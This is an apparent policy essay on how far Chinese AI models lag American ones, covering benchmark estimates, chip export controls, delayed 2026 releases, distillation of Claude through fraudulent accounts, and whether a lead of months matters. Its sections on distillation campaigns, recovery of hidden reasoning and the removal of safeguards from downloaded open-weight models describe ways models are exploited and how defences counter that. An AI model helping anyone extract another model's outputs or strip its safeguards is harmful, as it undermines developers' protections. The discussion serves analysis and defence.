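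CAISI's results fit that explanation. In its tests, DeepSeek's V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, from August 2025, than to the American models of early 2026, which DeepSeek had said it roughly equalled. It did nearly match the leaders in mathematics. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warns that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and outsiders can't easily check private tests. Britain's AI Security Institute rated V4 Pro more favourably, judging it and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comparable to closed models released four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports.

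Researchers don't agree on whether the gap is growing either. CAISI thinks it is. The British institute thinks it has shrunk, from six to ten months for most of 2025. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, also thinks open models are gaining. It looked at the length of task that models can complete and found that this doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. (Mozilla campaigns for open models.)

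Almost all estimates that measure the gap in months put it between four and ten, and seven is still a reasonable middle figure. The claim that the gap has closed is based mostly on percentages.

### Kimi K3 in July and November

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. At 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Artificial Analysis, a research firm that scores models mainly on practical tasks, ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had come out five weeks and one week earlier.

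scaling01 worked out K3's lag in several ways:

- On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the nearest American models.
- Trend lines on the same index put China 2.9 months behind.
- On Epoch AI's index, using a provisional score for K3, it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the nearest American models.
- Trend lines on Epoch AI's index put China 6.1 months behind.
- The same trend lines suggested that China would match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its release.

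So K3 was between five weeks and 11 months behind, depending on the measure. The two indexes differ mainly because Artificial Analysis gave 58 per cent of the weight to short coding problems and tasks in which a model acts on its own over several steps. K3 is very good at coding but did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

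Moonshot's own tests had the same bias. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, but none of them covered hacking or biology, and they included little serious mathematics. A joint American and British government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

In July the trend on the Artificial Analysis index pointed to Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. By late November the best Chinese model on it was K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 47 points. Ahmed reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 and that OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests since July, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones, so the two rankings aren't strictly comparable. But the American companies had also released much better models.

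A company's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, so a single release is a poor measure of how far behind the company usually is. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model every six months, and each one is six months behind the frontier when it appears. If the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, the company will be almost 12 months behind just before its next release, and nine months behind on average. The lag for China as a whole varies less, because several companies release models at different times. But anyone who measures the gap on the day of a big Chinese release will still tend to find it small.

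Epoch AI also produced the most recent estimate of the gap in months. According to Ahmed, it puts Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. That is close to the long-run average, so on this index K3's success in July did not start a lasting change.

### Turning chips into months

IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth about 13 months, which is how far behind Chinese models would be if only compute mattered. According to ChinaTalk, the ratio already includes the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

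If every doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time, the lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio:

lead in months = 13 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(16)

A fivefold advantage is then worth about 7.5 months and a tenfold one about 11. Going from fivefold to tenfold takes many chips but adds only about three months.

A fourfold advantage in chips is worth 6.5 months. IFP thinks Chinese developers make up about that much time by distilling American models, so 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to having four times as many chips. Subtracting 6.5 months from 13 leaves 6.5 months, almost exactly the lag that Epoch AI measures.

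The calculated lag matches the actual lag only under some assumptions. Adding ChinaTalk's two extra months for internal use makes the actual lag about nine months, which is longer than the calculated one. The compute ratio is also uncertain. If it is closer to seven, as estimates of China's total supply might suggest, compute alone gives a lead of nine months, and distillation would cut that to less than three. IFP's ratio compares leading laboratories rather than countries, which makes more sense for frontier models, but laboratories don't publish how many chips they use.

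### How the calculation could fail

If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months, the frontier must be advancing as if compute grew about 13-fold a year. The supply of chips is growing much more slowly than that. Nvidia's revenue, for example, only doubled in the year to July 2026. Much of the progress must therefore come from better algorithms and data, and the calculation assumes that Chinese developers get these improvements at the same time as American developers do. A 16-fold shortage of compute should put Chinese developers more than 13 months behind if they get the improvements later, and less if they have better methods of their own.

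It is also uncertain whether each doubling is worth the same. Epoch AI points out that some inventions, such as the Transformer (the design behind modern language models), save more compute the larger the training run is. That would make extra chips worth more to a company that already has many. But if larger training runs stopped producing much better models, China would catch up without getting any more chips.

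The calculation also assumes that a laboratory puts all its compute into its best model. Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025), compared a country short of chips to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make one flagship product but can't make many or sell them widely. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on a single big training run and do without them elsewhere.

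That seems to be what happened in 2025. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that the chip shortage hurt companies most after training, when they had to serve customers. A few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot acknowledged complaints that the model was slow. The lag of the best Chinese models may therefore understate the shortage's harm to Chinese AI as a whole.

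Export controls don't explain all of the American advantage in compute, because Chinese companies are also short of money, as Chan told Congress. According to the Stanford report, private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than 20 times the disclosed Chinese total, though the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic.

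If Chinese laboratories could buy any chips they liked but could afford only a quarter as many as their American rivals, they would still start 6.5 months behind by IFP's conversion. The controls would then account for only the other 6.5 of the 13 months. If the laboratories could afford half as many, the controls would account for almost ten months. There is no good estimate of how many they could have afforded, so the effect of the controls would remain uncertain even if the contribution of chips were known exactly.

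### Whether scarcity makes developers more efficient

People who think the controls have failed often argue that a shortage of chips forces Chinese engineers to find better methods. Anson Ho of Epoch AI partly agrees. A company with few chips has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of compute, while a company about to spend heavily on one training run would rather use methods it trusts.

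But he doubts that poorer laboratories innovate faster overall. Richer laboratories can run more experiments and hire better talent. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the lower cost of living in China. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, produced many of the most important inventions, including modern language models and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

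Ho notes that a small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would not do if copying could replace experiments.

However, at least one Chinese model has performed better than the computing power used to train it would predict. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, and guesses that GPT-5 took about 16 times as many. By IFP's conversion, Moonshot's model should have been about as good as an American model from October 2024. Its score on Epoch AI's index was between those of a Google model from March 2025 and an OpenAI model from April 2025, which put it only about seven months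 behind.

This is one model, and Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Training compute for a single model also isn't the same as the total compute IFP counts. Still, it shows that a Chinese developer can do much better than its chip supply would suggest, though not how. Moonshot may have used its chips more cleverly, learned from published research or trained on the outputs of American models.

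Chinese companies credit their own engineering. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to changes in the model's design and denies that they came from distillation. DeepSeek says V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation to keep track of the text it is working on. That would be especially valuable in China, which struggles to make such memory. Zhipu says GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models with two to three trillion.

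Those are the companies' own claims, but Chinese laboratories are indeed skilled at saving compute. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, they lead the world in research on making models more efficient, but mostly use these innovations to build products that imitate American ones. That would help them stay close to the frontier without giving them much chance of passing it.

K3 is also a poor example of a Chinese model built without American chips. The White House says Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand. If that is true, K3's success shows how valuable those chips are to Chinese developers and how badly the controls leaked.

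### What Chinese developers say about chips

Early in 2026, Chinese developers were pessimistic about overtaking American models before 2030. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said the gap with America might be "actually widening". In June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, which ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. Elon Musk predicted that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long".

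Tang's two statements are compatible, though he had just launched a model and had reason to sound confident. Matching the American models of June 2026 shortly before early 2027 would take about half a year, roughly China's usual lag, and the Americans could pull further ahead in the meantime.

A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that a shortage of chips and good training data had led some laboratories to distil from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". This makes it harder to say how much of the lag is due to chips, because Chinese companies might distil less if they had more chips. The effects of chips and distillation on the lag therefore can't simply be added together.

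### The delayed models of November 2026

The tighter rules on renting chips abroad should be a better test, because they change Chinese companies' access to compute on a known date. The first models to watch are Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which missed its planned November release, and Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4. A person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said K4 might not appear until around the middle of 2027.

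The new rule can't explain much of the delay to GLM-5.5 that had already happened by the end of November. It took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for data centres already serving Chinese companies. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation, and predicted that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

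The model may simply be hard to build. GLM-5.5 is supposed to have about three trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and big training runs often go wrong. Chinese companies also missed deadlines before the new rule. In 2025 DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged it to use, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025).

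Moonshot's case has more to do with chips. The Business Times reports that the company rents its training compute, mostly from foreign providers. A person who knows its operations said China didn't have enough capacity to replace that compute. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for compute in Europe. But defences against distillation have slowed it too, and the forecast of a year or more between big releases assumes that it loses all its overseas compute. All of this comes from unnamed people, some of whom may want the American rules to look effective or harmful.

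Chan told VOA that the effects of blocking distillation and losing compute should show up at different times. Developers mostly use other models' outputs in post-training, the later stage in which they refine a model for particular tasks, so blocking distillation delays the smaller updates between flagships. Losing compute does the most damage to pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. If he is right, the delays of late 2026 are better evidence of the effect of blocking distillation, and the effect of losing rented chips will become clearer in 2027.

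A chip shortage should also affect some companies more than others. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips abroad, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind their usual schedules in 2027 while DeepSeek keeps to its own, a chip shortage will be the most likely reason. If they all slip by about the same amount, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as losing access to American models they could learn from.

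If Moonshot had to wait 12 months between big releases instead of six, and its models were still as close to the frontier at release as before, its average lag would grow by three months and its lag just before each release by six. China as a whole would lose less if other companies kept to their schedules. Ahmed's estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind is therefore plausible, although he doesn't show how he reached it.

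## How much Chinese developers gain from American models

American companies' defences against distillation may have contributed, along with the chip rules, to the delays to Chinese models in late 2026. If so, Chinese developers had been getting something valuable from American models. It is hard to tell how much, partly because most people who publish figures have a stake in the answer.

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Companies often distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger ones this way, according to Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

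The teacher's answers are useful because good training data is expensive. Without them, a company that wants its model to write better software must pay programmers for examples or let the model learn by trial and error. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, explains that a teacher can write the examples, including the reasoning behind each answer, and filter out bad ones. It can also grade the student's attempts during trial and error. Almost any model can check a sum, but only a very good one can judge whether a large program still works after it has been rewritten in another programming language.

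Some imitation also makes later trial-and-error training more effective, because a model that never solves a problem has no successes to learn from. The American model runs on its owner's chips, so the Chinese developer can use its own chips for other work. The developer still needs plenty of chips. Toner points out that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but can't reproduce a whole model.

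### Other gains from coming second

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind another rider, where there is less wind and keeping up takes less effort. Distillation is only one way a trailing developer saves effort.

Developers who follow the leaders also learn which methods are worth trying. Epoch AI notes that several other laboratories soon followed OpenAI after it released o1, the first reasoning model. Researchers publish papers, gossip and change jobs, and even a rumour that a method works can save a rival months of failed experiments. American laboratories also pay a premium for the newest datasets and training exercises, which sellers often offer more widely a few months later at much lower prices.

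Some secrets are stolen. Toner told the Senate that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and that in January 2026 a court convicted a Chinese national, Linwei Ding, of taking confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. She doesn't say who was behind the OpenAI and Mercor thefts, so they are stronger evidence that such secrets are vulnerable to theft than that Chinese companies have them.

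### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Anthropic's Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer), and that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these.

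In June Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports. Its September figures, which appear in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), were much higher:

- Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges between May and July.
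- Moonshot made more than 23 million in the same months.
- DeepSeek made more than 12.1 million in two weeks of July.
- Zhipu made more than 3.4 million in June and July.

The two counts for Alibaba cover overlapping periods. Either Alibaba sent far more requests after Anthropic complained to the Senate, or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot secretly sent nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, and believes Moonshot trained on the answers. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of similar conduct, and Google has reported similar activity without naming the companies responsible.

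Anthropic can see who seems to be using its models and how much, but it can't see what a Chinese laboratory does with the answers. The amounts are large enough to be useful. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the worked examples DeepSeek used to train R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of the Claude data would exceed R1's dataset "by orders of magnitude", but by these estimates it would be about 8 to 20 times as large.

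On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses six companies of distilling American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and calls distillation the "core" of their strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are better evidence of how hard the companies tried than of how much they gained.

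The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3.

They also say that Moonshot used a lot of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable came out only about five weeks before K3, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers late in training, but those answers can hardly account for K3's basic abilities. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which presents selected cases, mentions only one distillation case involving the company's most advanced models. According to Infobae's summary, Zhipu tried to distil Fable and then turned to an older model.

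### The Chinese reply

China's Commerce Ministry called the agencies' accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. In July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's best model, the ministry had said that many American companies distil Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* reports.

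Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the case in more detail, pointing out that researchers at Stanford and Berkeley trained well-known models on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor launched a model without saying it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Anthropic, which complains of theft, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded pirated books.

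Cursor is a poor comparison, because Moonshot had published Kimi K2.5 for others to build on, while Anthropic doesn't let anyone use Claude from inside China. The university models are closer comparisons, though Toner says AI companies generally accept distillation by researchers who aren't building a competing product. The article is right that the law is unsettled, but whether distillation is theft doesn't affect how much a student model learns.

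The Fudan article's discussion of Chinese engineering is more relevant to that question. Developers can't learn from a model's answers how it was built or how to run it cheaply. Distillation therefore doesn't easily explain DeepSeek's methods for handling long texts with less computing, which have helped Chinese models stay competitive.

### What distillation is worth

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes most of China's success to distillation. It argues that Chinese models have consistently stayed a few months behind American ones, and that a cycle of distilling and releasing explains this better than independent innovation does. But IFP's formula also predicts a steady lag, without any copying, if the American advantage in compute stays about the same. Leaked ideas could also produce a steady lag.

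CNAS argues that Chinese developers must be benefiting from distillation, since they are competent companies in a ruthless market and would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error". This is a convincing reason to think they gain something, but even a small gain would make distillation worthwhile, because buying answers from Claude is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

Toner thinks distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely. Chan, of Brookings, also thinks it doesn't explain most of China's progress.

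The best-known estimate of the gain is IFP's, at about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk explains that IFP calibrated this partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, in which the company trained smaller models on R1's answers. Those experiments are only a rough guide, because DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning and wanted small models, while a company distilling Claude gets less information from it and wants to improve a very large model.

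ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers gain somewhat more than 6.5 months in total from following American ones, because distillation is only part of the gain. This is hard to reconcile with its other figures. If compute alone would put China 13 months behind, and the true lag is nine months once American companies' internal use of new models is included, following saves China four months in total. The gain can be larger only if American laboratories would also lead for other reasons, such as better methods. That seems quite likely, but it means the 6.5 months could easily be wrong by several months in either direction.

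Properly measuring how much Chinese developers gain from distilling American models would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that isolating the effect would take training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but this could be because programming is easier to distil or because Chinese companies care more about it.

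Some Chinese developers probably depend on distillation more than others. The newsletter Interconnected, whose writer visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, argues that developers distill mainly to make up for a shortage of good data. China has few companies that pay experts to produce it. Independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot therefore need American models more than laboratories inside big companies, which have data from their other businesses. The newsletter added that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the big companies distilling. Alibaba has since become the largest offender on Anthropic's list, so a big company with its own data evidently still finds Claude's answers useful.

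### How developers have responded

American developers now hide more of their models' reasoning and use software to flag requests that look like distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, according to ChinaTalk. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. These are the companies' own figures, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the new defences.

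A 99 per cent cut in data could also reduce the benefit by less than 99 per cent. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to very roughly 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. One per cent of that is 14 to 38 billion, more than twice as many tokens as in DeepSeek's worked examples for R1. Newer models may need much more data than R1 did, but a developer that has to be selective can ask for the most useful answers first.

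Hiding the reasoning also protects some skills better than others. If the answer to a mathematics problem is a single number, the reasoning is most of what a student model could learn from. But a customer who asks for a program has to receive the program, and a student model can learn from that even when the reasoning is hidden.

The security agencies recommend that companies share intelligence and slightly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Toner warns that measures against misuse are also likely to catch legitimate customers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share some information about distillation, but Anthropic says antitrust rules make this difficult and has asked Congress to help.

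### Withholding the models

Export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation when Anthropic accused Alibaba of it in June, Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*. The White House had promised in an April memorandum to help companies defend themselves and to explore ways of holding foreign distillers accountable. A House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish them.

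On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* that the department was worried China and other blacklisted countries could use the models against American interests. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everybody.

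*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the effect on allies, whose companies and governments lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They also lost a tool for defending their networks. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep a reserve of open-weight models, many of the best of which are Chinese.

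The restriction was brief. Commerce authorised the models' release to certain trusted partners, and Anthropic later released newer versions of Fable.

A licence rule like this is a poor way to stop distillation. Anthropic already barred Chinese companies from using Claude, and it says they used it anyway through fraudulent accounts. A company that lies about who it is won't apply for a licence, so the rule mainly burdens honest foreign customers. Turning a model off stops distillers, but it also cuts off every paying customer.

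### If American companies slow down

In December 2026 ChinaTalk argued that much of China's progress in AI depends on America's. China would therefore be less likely, it argued, to carry on at the same speed and take the lead during a slowdown than opponents of slowing down often suggest. mtslive similarly argues in *America First* that a laboratory that depends on another's models may be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead.

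ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American laboratories limit the compute they use or how much AI research they let AI do. This would shorten their lead, but probably by less than people expect. Halving their compute would shorten it by just over three months, by IFP's conversion.

In the other, laboratories keep working at full speed but hold new models back for longer to test their safety. Suppose China gains about six months by following American models, and American companies delay each release by an extra six months. Chinese developers would then be learning from models about six months older, so the true gap might not change much and could even grow. But the public would compare new Chinese models with older American ones and might well conclude that China had caught up. Delaying releases also doesn't stop staff from changing jobs or spies from stealing secrets.

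The safety of a research slowdown depends on how fast Chinese developers could advance with nothing new to copy. Suppose American laboratories drop to half their present speed. Chinese laboratories would close a seven-month lag in 14 months if they could keep up today's American pace on their own, but they would never catch up if they could manage less than half that pace.

We can't tell from IFP's estimate which is closer to the truth, because a country can be far behind the leader and still be progressing just as fast. But China would probably be slower by itself, since American laboratories produce far more of the important inventions, according to ChinaTalk. A slowdown would leave Chinese developers with fewer new ideas to borrow and fewer new models to distil.

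### When China no longer needs to follow

The argument for a slower leader gets weaker as Chinese developers become more independent. Interconnected argues that losing access to American models would be a temporary setback. Setting up companies to produce training data is much easier than building EUV machines, and if Chinese laboratories are willing to pay for data, someone will supply it. The newsletter Gradient Flow argues that relying too much on distillation limits how good a follower's models can get. If so, cutting Chinese laboratories off might eventually help them by forcing them to build their own supply of data.

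Chinese developers could also stop depending on American models by using AI to do AI research. ChinaTalk says that Chinese laboratories seem to have learned most from American models in programming, where they are now closest to the frontier. AI research is mostly programming, so this is the skill they would need to improve their models without copying. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped with its own training. Gradient Flow disagrees about how close Chinese laboratories are, and says that America's lead in coding agents is large and doesn't seem to be shrinking.

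A slowdown of a few months would probably leave many Chinese developers short of new American models to learn from before they could develop substitutes. A slowdown of several years would give them time to build a data industry and train models that could help with research. Keeping them behind would then depend mostly on a shortage of chips.

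## What a lead measured in months is worth, and what it costs

Suppose the tighter chip rules and the defences against distillation both work, and Chinese models fall from about seven months behind American ones to thirteen. The value of the extra six months depends on what kind of technology AI turns out to be. They could justify almost any sacrifice if the first country to build some future system gains lasting superiority over all others. They are worth much less if AI changes economies and armies over decades, as electricity did. If particular abilities, such as breaking into computers, are dangerous as soon as they exist, a few months may give people time to protect themselves.

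### Lasting superiority for whoever gets there first

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser when the controls began, and Tal Feldman think that most confident arguments about AI policy rest on unstated guesses about the future. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence (systems that far outpace humans and can improve themselves), whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier.

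The case for denial is strongest if superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing. The first country to build it could then gain an enduring economic and military advantage, and in the extreme case its lead would compound until nobody could catch up. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would have Washington control every layer of the chip supply chain as strictly as it could enforce. They expect much less from chip controls if copying is easy. The controls would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, though they might still gain some time if it was catching up through distillation or theft.

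So a threshold makes a lead of months valuable only if followers can't cross it soon afterwards. Up to now, Chinese developers have usually matched American models within a year. That might change once AI does most AI research, which is when supporters of denying China advanced AI expect leads to compound.

The leader would also have to use its lead. America's atomic monopoly lasted four years, and Washington did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Sullivan and Feldman say that if America reached superintelligence first, it would have to decide whether to keep others from getting it. Trying to stop a country with nuclear weapons could be extremely dangerous.

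Graylin questions the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", the usual term for this kind of superiority. So does Wang, a writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, who sees no clear end point to the competition and would rather America built more power stations, revived its manufacturing and worked out how to use AI. Even Anthropic says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line.

In February 2026 Brookings argued that strict controls on high-end chips made sense if superintelligence was close, but that it no longer seemed close because larger models were bringing only modest improvements. Tying the controls to superintelligence is reasonable, but the claim that progress had slowed looked wrong two months later, when Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview.

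China may not be racing for superintelligence. According to War on the Rocks, there is little public evidence that the Chinese state sees such a breakthrough as a serious threat in the medium term, and its officials care more about getting AI into wide use. But Sullivan and Feldman think China would start racing immediately if America succeeded. The number of chips it had by then would affect how fast it could go, so the controls might matter even if Beijing isn't trying very hard now.

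### Decades of learning to use it

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Jeffrey Ding says he thinks America is preparing for a sprint to invent artificial general intelligence when it should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon", in which countries gradually spread AI through their economies.

His argument comes from the history of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer. These keep improving, come to be used almost everywhere, and need changes in other technologies before they are of much use. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) describe factories that replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor and saved very little energy. The big gains came only after owners rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that electricity did not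 raise American productivity until four decades after the first dynamo.

The country that gained most from a new technology often wasn't the one that invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany were more scientifically advanced than the United States and made very sophisticated machine tools. But American industry used machine tools much more widely, partly because the United States trained so many mechanical engineers, as Ding explains in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race* (2022). If AI follows the same pattern, he thinks its effect on national productivity could take four decades to appear. That would be the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the 2010s.

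AI could spread faster than electricity did, since a company can start using a new model without rebuilding its factory. AI might also help companies adopt it. Ding replies in ChinAI with the case of three OpenAI engineers who built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and had to reorganise their work around supervising the AI. This is good evidence that companies will have to change how they work, but it doesn't show that the change will take decades.

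Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, also rejects the idea of a single race. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he expects a lasting split, with American companies ahead in the most advanced AI services and Chinese companies ahead in cheap models and in putting AI into machines and factories. He says the best Chinese models are already almost as good as the best American ones at drafting text, writing routine code and answering customers. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate races, including those to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

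Ding (2023) told the Senate in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* that China is much weaker at spreading technology than at inventing it. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. Hao Chen, a researcher at Harvard, is more impressed by how Beijing gets local governments, investors and manufacturers to push a technology together. He says in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that several Chinese makers of humanoid robots have each passed 1,000 units and won contracts with big manufacturers. Those numbers are still tiny for China's factories, and he thinks the robots' main technical problems could take five to ten years to solve.

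Chip controls still serve a purpose on this view, because deploying AI widely also takes chips. Kahl worries that selling China better chips would help its companies spread their technology around the world. But the number of chips China had would matter much more than whether its models were seven or thirteen months behind.

### Dangerous abilities and time to prepare

Unlike a factory owner, an attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce to use AI. The attacker needs a capable model, enough chips to run it, and a target with an unpatched vulnerability.

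The main example of what early access can do for defenders is Mythos, which helped the makers of Firefox fix many bugs in a month. But this kind of lead can end suddenly, because Chinese laboratories often release open-weight models, and anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. Criminals might then get a new hacking ability at the same time as the Chinese state.

Ding isn't convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders. He points out that Mythos also showed that many of Firefox's systems were already fairly well protected. He accepts that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early use of a Chinese Mythos, but says it is unclear who the rules cover. He may be right about Firefox, which has expert developers and updates itself, but a hospital with twenty-year-old equipment is in much more danger and will need much longer to prepare.

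All three views could be true at once, since AI could take decades to change factories and weeks to change hacking, but they predict different things. If there is a threshold, China's lag should grow once American laboratories hand most of their research to AI, and persist long after Chinese laboratories do the same. If Ding is right, models should improve for years before national productivity changes much, and the biggest gains should go to countries with plenty of engineers who can apply AI. If the main danger comes from particular abilities, attacks should increase sharply when a new kind of model becomes widely available, and do less damage where defenders had it first.

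### What the Chinese military can do without frontier models

Many military and police tasks don't need a very good model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers published since 2024. In one, members of a People's Liberation Army (PLA) unit, possibly part of its missile force, distilled OpenAI's old GPT-3.5 into smaller models that could summarise computer code almost as well. In another, an engineer at a state-owned electronics group shrank security models to run on the processors inside street cameras, where they can pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. Export controls on data-centre chips do very little to stop this. Researchers at PLA universities have also studied how to copy and attack commercial models.

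The evidence that the PLA studies AI is stronger than the evidence that it uses AI in military operations, because most of this work consists of experiments and proposals. For example, Cheung says that a defence research institute has built tools for gathering intelligence and tracing cyberattacks, but the paper cited for this is a survey of the field. The papers also come out a year or two after the research, so they describe experiments with models from 2023 and 2024 and could easily understate what the PLA can do now.

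Anthropic says the PLA is buying DeepSeek models for hacking as well as for drone swarms. Anthropic and Ding disagree about how long it takes to get a purchased system working in a war. Anthropic says a government can put a new ability into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding replies that Anthropic's evidence is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the development cycle for military equipment has shrunk to weeks. Ding also says people have exaggerated how much drones use AI.

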